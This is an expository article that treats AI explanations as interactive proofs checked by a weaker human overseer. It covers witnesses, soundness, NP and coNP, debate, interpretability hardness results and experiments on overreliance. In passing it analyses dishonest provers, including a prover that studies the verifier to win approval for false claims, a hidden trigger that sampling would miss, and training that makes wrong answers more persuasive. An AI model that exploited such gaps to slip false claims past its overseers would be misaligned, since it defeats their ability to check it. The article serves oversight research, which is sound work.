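# Interactive proofs as a model of what explanations can certify to a weaker overseer

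## What it means to certify a claim to a weaker checker

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted party exchanges messages with a party that has little time, trying to get it to accept a claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and it became a central part of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require. AI oversight researchers have since taken it up because a person who asks a strong AI system a hard question is in much the same position as the party with little time. The system may explain its answer at length without giving the person a way to check it, and complexity theory has theorems about when an explanation makes checking possible.

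Someone told that 8051 is composite (a product of smaller whole numbers) will probably not see why. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls being given five minutes to factor it in a school mathematics contest around 1960. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever method, then tried divisors one by one and ran out of time. But anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm within a minute that 83 × 97 = 8051.

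Trying the primes in order reaches 83 at the twenty-third attempt, so being given the factors of a four-digit number reduces the work only modestly. The reduction grows fast, because every two extra digits multiply the number of candidate divisors by about ten. In 1996, researchers used the number field sieve to factor a 130-digit number. Trial division on a number of that size could mean testing something like 10<sup>65</sup> candidates, while multiplying two 65-digit factors by the school method takes 4,225 single-digit products. Better methods than trial division exist, but nobody knows one for ordinary computers that keeps the number of steps anywhere near what multiplication needs.

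### The parties and the two guarantees

The *prover* is the powerful, untrusted party that argues for a claim, such as whoever writes down 83 × 97. The *verifier* has limited time and accepts or rejects the claim. In the analogy, the prover is the AI system that explains and the verifier is the human overseer. Theorists usually let the prover compute without limit and restrict the verifier to *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers runs in polynomial time because it takes about *n*² steps, but trial division on an *n*-digit number doesn't, because it takes up to about 10<sup>*n*/2</sup> steps.

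A *witness*, or certificate, is a written proof that the verifier can check in polynomial time without asking anything. The line "83 × 97" is a witness for the claim that 8051 is composite. In symbols, a class of claims has witnesses when there is a polynomial-time verifier *V* and a polynomial *p* such that, for every claim *x*,

$$x \text{ is true} \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w)=1.$$

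*Completeness* is the guarantee that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. If a number is composite, the prover can present two factors, and the verifier will accept them. *Soundness* is the guarantee that no prover can get a false claim accepted. For example, 8053 is prime, so no prover, however clever, can convince the verifier that it is composite by producing two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8053.

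Soundness depends on how the verifier checks, not on the prover's honesty. A hurried verifier who checks only the last digit and the rough size would accept 59 × 137 as a factorization of 8053, because the actual product, 8083, also ends in 3 and is slightly over 8000.

Many proof systems guarantee soundness only "except with small probability", as the same false claim illustrates. Suppose the verifier picks one of the ten primes from 2 to 29 at random, divides both 8053 and the claimed product by it, and compares the remainders. True factors always pass. The false pair's product is off by 30, so it passes only if the verifier picks 2, 3 or 5, which has a probability of three in ten. Five independent picks reduce that to about one in 400. A guarantee has to cover every false pair, so the verifier would need a larger set of primes. A common convention requires the verifier to accept true claims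 with probability above two thirds and false ones with probability below one third, because repetition can then make both errors as small as desired.

Some checks rely on an *oracle*, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines an oracle as a function from strings of a fixed length to a single bit. A machine writes down its query and reads the reply one step later. For example, a sealed device that shows a green light for composite numbers would be an oracle. Its owner can type in 8051 and see green, but has no arithmetic to follow. In work on AI oversight, the oracle usually represents human judgement, since people can tell whether a contract clause is fair without being able to write out the procedure they used. This modelling choice changes which theorems hold.

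### What the factors add to a number that already fixes them

It is odd that being told 8051 = 83 × 97 is useful, because anyone who has the number 8051 already has everything needed to work out its factors.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn the oddity into a proposition. A decision-maker sees the features *X* of a case and a model's prediction *Ŷ*, and may also see an explanation *Z* that some fixed procedure computes from *X* and *Ŷ*. Write *R* for the expected payoff of an ideal Bayesian agent, one who knows exactly how all these signals go together with the truth and always picks the best action. Then

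$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

The proof compares two bundles of signals, (*X*, *Ŷ*) and (*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*). An agent who has the first can compute *Z* unaided, and an agent who has the second can discard *Z*, so each bundle can be produced from the other. David Blackwell proved that if one signal can be produced from another, the second is worth at least as much in every decision problem. The two bundles are therefore worth the same. It follows that if *X* includes everything the model saw, the ideal agent gains nothing from *Ŷ* either. For example, an agent with unlimited computation who is given 8051 can work out for itself that the number is composite and find its factors.

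Expecting an explanation of this kind to help therefore assumes a reader with limits. Guo and colleagues describe two such readers. One sees only a blurred version of the features, and gains if the explanation is easier to connect with the truth than the features are. The other holds correct beliefs but chooses actions with some noise, and gains if the explanation helps in estimating whether the prediction is right. A reader who knows nothing of how features or predictions relate to the truth gains nothing unless the explanation gives the odds outright, just as 83 × 97 is no use to someone who cannot multiply. In a medical example built from patient records and chest radiographs, Guo and colleagues estimate that perfect use of the features would raise the expected score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a decision-maker would get from base rates alone. The explanations they tried added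 much less than that by themselves. Most of the value was in the radiographs, for a reader able to extract it.

The proposition applies only when the explanation comes from material the overseer already has. If an AI system has read a file the overseer never saw, its explanation is partly testimony. Even an ideal reasoner can learn something new from that testimony, but the overseer cannot confirm it through any amount of calculation on its own data.

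Ordinary information theory has no room for the limited reader. In Claude Shannon's theory, processing a signal cannot increase what it reveals about anything else, a result that goes by the name of the data processing inequality. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, rebuild the measure around an observer who can use only some methods of prediction. Call the set of permitted methods 𝒱. The observer's remaining uncertainty about *Y* after seeing *X* is the smallest average surprise that any permitted method achieves:

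$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

The usable information is the drop from the uncertainty without *X*:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

These quantities equal Shannon's if 𝒱 contains every possible method, but if it contains only feasible ones, the data processing inequality can fail. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The public key and the ciphertext together determine the plain text, so decryption adds no information in Shannon's sense, but a human reader can predict hardly anything from the ciphertext and a great deal from the plain text.

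Factoring gives a numerical example. Let *N* be the product of two large random primes, and let *Y* be the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 4. The remainder is 1 or 3, about equally often, and *N* determines it completely, so the Shannon information *N* carries about *Y* is one bit. But no known fast method predicts *Y* from *N* noticeably better than a coin toss, so for an observer limited to fast methods, the usable information appears to be about zero. If the observer is also given the factors, it can divide the smaller one by 4 (for 8051 = 83 × 97, the remainder is 3). The usable information then rises to one bit, while the Shannon information stays the same. *Conditional probing* (2021) provides a way to measure what an explanation adds, which is how much better the observer predicts from the baseline data plus the extra signal than from the baseline data with a blank in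 the signal's place. Here *N* is the baseline and the factors are the signal, which adds about one bit.

The order in which an observer reads information also matters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares reading two primes followed by their product with reading the product first. The product is predictable once the primes are known, but if the product comes first, the primes look close to random to an observer with bounded time. The paper proves that for one-way permutations, which rearrange a set of strings and are easy to compute but hard to invert, the total time-bounded uncertainty depends on the order, whereas the total Shannon entropy is the same in either order.

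Xu and colleagues write that computation can "create usable information", whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) holds that a computed feature creates nothing new and only makes existing information more usable. This difference in wording does not affect the mathematics. In either description, the prover does work that the observer could not do and hands over the result in a form the observer can use.

### Convincing, giving understanding, certifying

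All of these measures assume that explanations come from a fixed source whose behavior is known, at least on average. Usable information is an average over a given distribution of data, and the ideal agent of Guo and colleagues knows how explanations and truth are related. Neither framework covers a prover who studies the verifier and then chooses what to write, whereas soundness must hold against every prover, including the worst. If explanations of the form "*a* × *b*" have been right so far, a statistical observer learns to rely on them and will wrongly accept 59 × 137 as a factorization of 8053.

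An explanation can do three things for its reader, and it sometimes does one without another. It can *convince* the reader that a claim is true. It can *give understanding* of why the claim holds or how someone found it. It can also *certify* the claim, which means that the reader runs a check that would have failed if the claim were false.

The trick that Pomerance missed in the contest was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A reader who understands this can factor 8099 at sight, as 89 × 91. The bare line "83 × 97" certifies the factorization of 8051 just as well, but the reader doesn't learn the method from it. Conversely, an account of how an AI system weighed the evidence may be faithful and instructive, yet give the reader no way to tell whether the answer is right.

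Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this explains a run of disappointing experiments. Researchers had hoped that people who received an AI system's advice with an explanation would outperform both the system and people working alone. Fok and Weld list 29 experimental settings. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, for instance by marking a path through a maze, and the combined team outperformed both every time. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people check the answer. The team fell short in 21 of these, and in the remaining three it did well, but so did teams that saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the experiments had been published, so the split is weaker evidence than it seems. However, a meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite supports the broad finding,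 as it found that explanations did not significantly improve people's decisions.

Explanations can easily persuade people. Several of the studies that Fok and Weld review found that people trusted a system's advice more simply because it came with an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. If the system is usually right, that extra trust improves the results and can be mistaken for oversight.

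When theorists say that a prover "convinces" a verifier, they mean only that the verifier's check passed. This certifies the claim because of the soundness guarantee, which makes the check unlikely to pass if the claim is false.

### Which claims a weak verifier can certify

How much a verifier can certify depends on the rules of the exchange. Complexity theory records the answer by sorting yes-or-no questions into classes.

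*P* contains the questions that a polynomial-time verifier can settle alone, such as "Is 8051 composite?" *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that a polynomial-time check can tell whether a number is prime, and such a check need not find any factors. Mathematicians proved 2<sup>251</sup> − 1 composite about a century before a Cray computer finished factoring it in 1984. So for plain compositeness, being given the factors only saves the verifier work it could in principle have done itself. The verifier does seem to need the factors when the claim is about where they lie, as in "this number has a factor between 2 and *k*", which no known polynomial-time method decides.

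*NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness, meaning evidence that can be checked quickly. One example is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Finding such a colouring may take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each border once.

*coNP* contains the questions for which every "no" has a short witness. One example is "Is this map impossible to colour with three colours?" A single valid colouring shows that the answer is "no", but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would establish a "yes" whenever it is true. A collection of failed colourings is not enough. Claims about factors belong to both NP and coNP. For example, the equation 83 × 97 = 8051, with a check that 83 and 97 are prime, also proves that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 82.

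*PSPACE* contains every problem a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited.

*NEXP* contains the questions whose "yes" answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long. Suppose a short program describes a map of 2<sup>100</sup> regions by computing whether any two of them touch. One question in *NEXP* is whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that touching regions always differ. A valid colouring would be a witness, but it would be too long for any verifier to read.

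P lies inside both NP and coNP, these lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP. How much larger each class is than the one before is mostly conjecture. Nobody has even proved that PSPACE contains anything outside P, although NEXP is known to be larger than NP.

Each form of explanation corresponds to a proof system, and each proof system to a class.

| Form of explanation | What the verifier does | Proof system | Class |
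|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | Works the question out alone | None, only direct computation | P |
| Written justification | Checks one written witness | NP proof | NP |
| Questioned explainer | Puts random questions to one prover over many rounds | Interactive proof | PSPACE |
| Competing explainers | Judges two opposed provers over many turns | Debate | PSPACE |
| Competing explainers under cross-examination | Also questions copies of a debater that cannot see each other's answers | Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |

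Much of this matching comes from Irving and colleagues. They pair P with supervised learning, where people can supply the right answers themselves, and NP with reinforcement learning, where people can only judge a system's answers. They call the class results "analogies only", since nobody expects a trainable system to solve everything in PSPACE. The classes in the table show what the rules of exchange allow when provers have unlimited computing power and, in the debate rows, when each side also argues as well as possible.

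A verifier can check claims in PSPACE, rather than only NP, if it can ask questions that a lying prover cannot foresee. Competing provers reach the same class, so a second prover is redundant as long as the verifier can write out the standard of correctness in full as mathematics. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem for a single questioned prover fails when the standard includes an oracle, as it does when it depends on human judgement, and that competition between provers can then restore efficient checking.

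## A one-shot explanation as a written proof

An AI system that answers a question, adds a justification and takes no further questions gives the overseer a single written proof, or witness, to check. Irving and colleagues model this case by replacing the human with a polynomial-time algorithm *H*, which reads a question *q* and a supplied text *x* and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject. A class of claims is in NP if, for some such *H* and some polynomial *p*, a claim *q* is true exactly when an *x* of length at most *p*(|*q*|) makes *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. The definition limits the length of *x*, since the overseer has to read it, but doesn't restrict how the prover finds *x* or how long the search takes. Acceptance shows that *q* is true, but *q* may still be true after a rejection, because a different *x* might be accepted.

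### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Many useful explanations fit the definition. If the claim is that a program crashes on some input, the witness is that input, and the overseer runs the program on it. If the claim is that a lease lets the landlord end it early, the witness is the page and line number of the clause. If the claim is that forty exams fit into ten time slots without any student having two at once, the witness is a timetable. There are 10<sup>40</sup> ways to assign the exams to slots, but the overseer only has to check that no two exams with a student in common share a slot, which involves at most 780 pairs.

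The opposite claims are that the program never crashes, that the lease has no such clause and that no timetable works. Here an *x* can only do damage. If *H* now checks whether *x* is a flaw, the claim has the coNP form:

$$q \text{ is true} \iff \forall x \text{ with } |x| \le p(|q|),\ H(q,x)=0.$$

A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years, so a report listing ten thousand passed tests leaves nearly all of them untested. The lease is easier to check because the overseer can read it in polynomial time, but they still have to read all of it to verify the sentence "I found no such clause".

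Some claims that nothing is wrong have short proofs. If one student takes eleven of the forty exams, ten slots cannot be enough, and the list of those eleven exams proves it. But a timetable can be impossible for reasons that no such list captures, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that covers every impossible case. One exists if and only if NP equals coNP, which is an open question, though most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ. A proof that they differ would also show that P and NP differ. If P equaled NP, a verifier could answer any NP question alone and answer its negation by flipping the output, so NP would equal coNP.

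This matters for oversight because people often want assurance of the coNP kind, for example that the code has no security hole or that no study contradicts the recommendation. A claim that something is the best option combines an NP claim with a coNP claim. A working ten-slot timetable proves that ten slots are enough, but proving that nine are too few requires ruling out every nine-slot timetable.

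### Explanations that name the decisive features

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) imagine a journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers. An author asks why their paper was rejected, and the editor replies that it had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and that nothing else about it mattered. This reply implies that the system would reject every possible paper with those two features, not just this one.

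Let the model *M* take *n* yes-or-no features and output 0 or 1. An explanation keeps some features of the input *x* at their actual values and leaves the others blank. A *completion* fills in the blanks with any values. The kept features are a *sufficient reason* if *M*(*x*′) = *M*(*x*) for every completion *x*′.

Suppose there are 30 features and the explanation fixes 5. The other 25 can vary, giving 2<sup>25</sup> = 33,554,432 completions. One completion with a different output refutes the explanation, so the claim has the coNP form. A person trying one completion per second nonstop would need about 388 days to try them all. A computer can do this quickly, but with 100 features and 5 fixed there are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> completions, too many for any computer to try.

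The checker can skip the enumeration if the model is simple enough. A *perceptron* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. To test whether five features suffice for the output 1, the checker sets each free feature to whichever value makes the total lower. If the fixed features and the constant contribute 9, and the free features can subtract at most 7, the total is always at least 2, so this one calculation shows that the output is 1 for all 33.5 million completions.

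In a *multilayer perceptron*, the basic form of neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, so there is no obvious worst case to try. Barceló and colleagues prove that such a network can compute any logical formula. A unit that computes max(0, 1 − *a*) acts as "not *a*", and one that computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) acts as "*a* and *b*". Checking whether the network's output is always 1 when no features are fixed is then the same as checking whether the formula is true under every assignment. That problem is *coNP-complete*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in coNP.

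Barceló and colleagues studied four questions about three kinds of model. The third kind, a free binary decision diagram, is a flow chart that tests each feature at most once on any path. Decision trees are a special case.

| Question about the model | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features suffice for the output? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Does some set of at most *k* features suffice? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
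| Would changing at most *k* features alter the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many completions give the output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains claims of the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y*", here that some set of features fixes the output however the other features are filled in. #P is the class of problems that count witnesses instead of finding one. In the third row, the editor replies instead that the system would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. This reply is a proper witness even for a neural network, because the author can make the changes and run the model once to see whether the output flips. Only the claim that no smaller change would have worked is hard to check.

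Later work has found the same hardness in models that people tend to regard as transparent. A nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the most similar past cases, which anyone can look up. Yet *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that checking a sufficient reason can be coNP-complete once three or more neighbours vote. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that even for a perceptron, it is hard to check whether a set of features would settle the output for every input, not just the one at hand. For a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) cites a proof that finding a sufficient reason with no feature to spare is complete for Dᵖ, a class that joins an NP claim to a coNP claim. Here the NP claim is that no feature can be spared, and its witness is one failing completion for each feature dropped.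 The coNP claim is that the features suffice, and it has no such witness.

One way out is to claim less. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) calls a set *S* of features *δ-relevant* for a classifier Φ if fixing those features preserves the output with probability at least δ when the others take random values:

$$\Pr_{y}\big[\Phi(y)=\Phi(x)\,\big|\,y_S=x_S\big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

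*The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) proves that deciding whether a small set of this kind exists is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class that theorists assume to be much harder than NP. It also proves that no polynomial-time method can reasonably approximate the size of the smallest set unless P = NP. These results concern the prover's work, but the reader can check a proposed set by sampling if a margin of error is acceptable. However many features there are, a thousand random completions are enough to distinguish a set that preserves the output 95% of the time from one that preserves it at most 85% of the time, with less than a 1% chance of error.

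The weaker claim doesn't cover rare exceptions. If one completion in a million flips the output, a thousand samples will miss it 99.9% of the time, so this kind of testing could overlook a trigger that someone had deliberately hidden in the model.

All the hardness results describe worst cases, so particular networks may be easier to check. Conversely, the table classes a perceptron with ten thousand weights as easy, though nobody could check it by hand. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability. Even a faster algorithm wouldn't show whether a decision was right, because a sufficient reason is a statement about the model. Someone who checks all 33.5 million completions has certified that the system rejects every such paper, but still doesn't know whether this one should have been rejected.

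### Explanations with no test to fail

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier. Unlike a sufficient reason, it usually comes with no definite claim that a viewer could refute. The software draws maps for right and wrong classifications alike, and the viewer has no rule for which maps to reject. Viewers who accept an answer whenever its map looks sensible are applying an *H* of their own, but nothing guarantees that it rejects wrong answers.

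A fluent rationale also doesn't certify its conclusion unless the reader can check its steps. A derivation is a witness if each line follows from the last by school algebra. A paragraph that weighs the considerations and favors one side may be excellent, but it isn't a witness, because it would read much the same if its conclusion were false.

Explanations in the same format can also differ in whether they prove the answer. Fok and Weld compare two that highlight words in a text. In the first, an AI system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, which is conclusive. In the second, it classifies a film review as positive and highlights early praise for the special effects, though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. One sentence is enough to support the answer about Einstein, but whether a review is positive depends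 on the whole text, and a highlight cannot show that the rest of the text doesn't outweigh it.

Maps and highlights sometimes expose an error. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and the map highlights an artifact outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. First, systems often err for plausible reasons, so the map doesn't reveal the error. Second, systems can be right for a bad reason, and the doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis. Even a careful doctor has to start again from the scan in that case.

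### Why verification might be the deciding factor

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve joint decisions only by letting people verify the answer, but the experiments behind this thesis differ in more than verifiability. Of the 24 settings that did not allow verification, 18 used lists or highlights of important features, on tasks such as predicting reoffending or income and detecting fake reviews. None of the five successes, which all allowed verification, used these. Written rationales appeared in three of the 24 settings and four of the five successes. The successes were on trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two multiple-choice tasks. People could interact with the system in both multiple-choice tasks, so only three successes involved a one-shot explanation.

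If a person can reliably check an AI system's recommendations, even a very inaccurate system helps a little, because its mistakes do no harm beyond the time spent checking. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, working with an AI system that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations reveal perfectly whether it is right. Avery accepts the correct recommendations and works out the rest alone, so the pair is right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

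They also argue that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than *faithfulness*, meaning that an explanation reflects how the system reached its answer. This fits the view of an explanation as a proof, since the line 83 × 97 = 8051 certifies the factors whether the prover ran a sieve or guessed. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to predict what the system will do next.

To illustrate verification, Fok and Weld compare mazes with NP-complete problems, because finding a way through is slow but checking a drawn path is quick. The comparison is loose, since a computer can solve a maze in time roughly proportional to the number of cells. Mazes therefore belong to P, and the path saves the reader a search that is tedious but feasible. Fok and Weld add that the check works in one direction only, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution.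 Whenever a flat maze has no solution, though, an unbroken line of wall separates the entrance from the exit, and pointing out that line proves there is no way through.

Another of their examples is the task of saying which of three exits is nearest. They conjecture that a path to the recommended exit would not help people much, while the shortest paths to all three would, since people could compare the lengths. But this works only if the prover is honest about the paths being the shortest ones, because people can't quickly check that. A dishonest prover could draw a roundabout route to the nearest exit and win approval for another.

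### What checking costs a person

In complexity theory, any polynomial-time check counts as feasible, but people may skip a check they could do because it takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants.

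Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured *overreliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

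The first study, with 340 participants, varied the size of the maze. The table gives the estimated reduction in overreliance from adding a highlighted path. The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no difference.

| Maze | Reduction from the highlighted path | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
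| 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

The effect was clear only in the largest mazes. The researchers had also predicted one in the middle-sized mazes but did not find it. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough, which fits their theory, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

The second study, which is the most telling for the proof view, replaced the highlighted path with the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). Both versions contain the same witness, and a patient reader can check either in time proportional to its length. Yet overreliance was clearly higher with the written path in both medium and large mazes, and in an exploratory analysis the written path was no better than no explanation.

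The third study tested whether overreliance could fall to zero. In one version, the highlight turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. That is a small sample. The blue line is also more than the prover's witness, because something had already checked the path and marked the error. An untrusted system is unlikely to mark its own errors, but a small trusted program could mark them, since detecting a crossed wall is easy.

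In the fourth study, people also relied less on wrong suggestions when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the fifth, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation, and they valued a highlighted path about 19 credits more than a written explanation.

These results support the idea that whether people check an explanation depends on how much effort checking takes. But Vasconcelos and colleagues used what they call "perfect" explanations, in which a correct answer always came with a valid path and a wrong answer always came with a visible break. The design therefore guaranteed completeness and soundness, which real explanations do not, and varied only the reader's effort.

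### Newer tests with language models

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, removed that guarantee. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular-science articles. About 30% of the answers were false. One group could open the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked most relevant, and a third saw only a language model's explanation. The last two columns are calculated from the reported averages.

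| Support | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | True answers accepted (derived) | False answers accepted (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 84% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 98% | about 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. With the explanation, people accepted nearly all the true answers and more than half of the false ones, which in the language of proofs is completeness without soundness. With the paragraphs, people made the opposite mistake and rejected some true answers, perhaps because none of the three paragraphs contained the supporting sentence.

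The design somewhat exaggerates the danger. The instructions described the explanation as a check by a different AI, while the prompt asked the model to justify the answer, and this group could not consult the article. Someone who believes an independent checker has reviewed the answer has a decent reason to accept it. Still, anyone who adds an AI-written explanation to an AI-written answer is likely to create a similar situation.

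*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures whether justifications help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. It sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without a justification. The score is raters' accuracy with the justification, averaged equally over the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time has a raw accuracy of 90% but a score of 50%.

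In a small test, 19 undergraduates judged competition-level mathematics answers with 83.6% accuracy from the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification. Each student made eight judgments per condition, so the gap is about four judgments, and the justifications made no visible difference. The rest of the evidence comes from language models acting as raters. More accurate models tended to produce less verifiable justifications, mainly for wrong answers. Direct preference optimization trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. For one small model, it reduced raters' success at catching wrong answers they had previously missed, from 0.717 to 0.602. The researchers suspect that the training made wrong answers more fluent and so removed the clues to their errors.

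Some of this evidence counts against the view that explanations help by making answers easier to check. Zhu and colleagues rewrote the justifications in simpler language, in numbered steps or in a more professional style. On grade-school arithmetic, all three versions lowered the score for all three models tested, and elsewhere the effects were small and mixed. Adding new information did help. For mathematics, they added notes on where the answer disagreed with other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions, labels from a stronger model that had checked each claim. But the raters were language models, which don't get tired of reading in the way people do, so the maze results still hold as a finding about people. The two sets of results are consistent if making a check easier helps only when the explanation contains something to check. That may be why some researchers train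 models to write checkable solutions instead of rewriting the prose afterwards.

An answer can also mislead without an explanation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two leading answers to 122 low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose well above the baseline on the 46 questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully improve on the 76 it got wrong. This asymmetry did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

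*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds that contrastive explanations, which present the case for more than one answer, reduce overreliance but make people reject more good advice.

### Explanations for other purposes

Some explanations are meant to persuade the user rather than to make an answer checkable. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) addresses users who ignore good advice, and proposes showing them supporting explanations when their trust is low. The hypothesis is that they will then reject good advice less often, without an equal increase in how often they accept bad advice. Whether this helps depends on how good the advice is.

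Fok and Weld also allow for reliance without verification. If a person is right 60% of the time and a system 99.999% of the time, deferring to the system is sensible even when nobody can check the answer. The justification is then the system's track record, which supports the next answer only if the system keeps behaving as it did before.

They add that explanations may be better suited to debugging a model, auditing it or learning something new from it than to individual decisions. An audit has the same asymmetry as a bug hunt. If an auditor changes only the ethnicity in a loan application and the model's decision flips, that pair of applications proves that the model uses ethnicity, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it. But if the decision stays the same on a thousand applications, that does not prove that the model never uses ethnicity.

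## Questioning a single explainer

Anyone who writes a justification has to answer in advance every question a reader might raise. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) contrast proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class", where listeners may interrupt. Their verifier can toss coins and exchange messages with the prover, which is enough to certify claims such as "no timetable works".

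### Confirming a difference the verifier cannot see

A *graph* is a set of numbered points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other, and the renumbering is a witness that they are the same. No known kind of short witness covers every pair of graphs that differ, and checking every renumbering of a graph with only 20 points means ruling out about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> of them. Some differences are easy to spot, such as the difference between a ring of six points and two separate triangles, but large graphs can share every simple feature and still differ. In 2016 László Babai published a method far faster than trying every renumbering, but it does not run in polynomial time.

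Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, found a way for a prover to certify that two graphs *G*₁ and *G*₂ differ:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose *G*₁ or *G*₂, renumbers its points at random and sends the result, *H*, to the prover.
2. The prover says which graph *H* came from.
3. The verifier accepts if the prover is right.

If the graphs differ, *H* matches only one of them, and a prover with unlimited time can work out which. If they are isomorphic, random renumberings of *G*₁ and *G*₂ have the same distribution, so *H* reveals nothing about the coin toss and any prover is right half the time. A prover who falsely claims that the graphs differ passes twenty repetitions with probability about one in a million.

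Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, compare an interactive proof to testing a woman who says she can tell Coke from Pepsi. Someone who tastes no difference can still test her by pouring drinks out of her sight fifty times and asking her to identify each one.

The verifier knows the right answer to each question because it made *H*, yet the prover's answers certify a claim the verifier could not have checked alone. This is stronger evidence than a good track record on cases with known answers, because the questions test the claim itself, and no prover can beat chance if the claim is false. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier only has to trust its own coin flips.

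In general, a class of claims has an interactive proof if there is a polynomial-time verifier *V* with random coins such that, for every claim *x*,

$$x \text{ is true} \Rightarrow \text{for some prover } P,\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \ge \tfrac23,$$

$$x \text{ is false} \Rightarrow \text{for every prover } P,\ \Pr[V \text{ accepts}] \le \tfrac13.$$

The class of all problems with such proofs is *IP*.

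### Why the questions must be unpredictable

Asking questions does not by itself expand what a verifier can certify. Arora and Barak prove that a verifier who tosses no coins can certify only the claims in NP, however many questions it asks. The claim and the earlier answers determine each question, so the prover can work out the whole exchange in advance and write it down as an ordinary witness. The verifier can then read this transcript and confirm that it would have asked those questions and accepted at the end.

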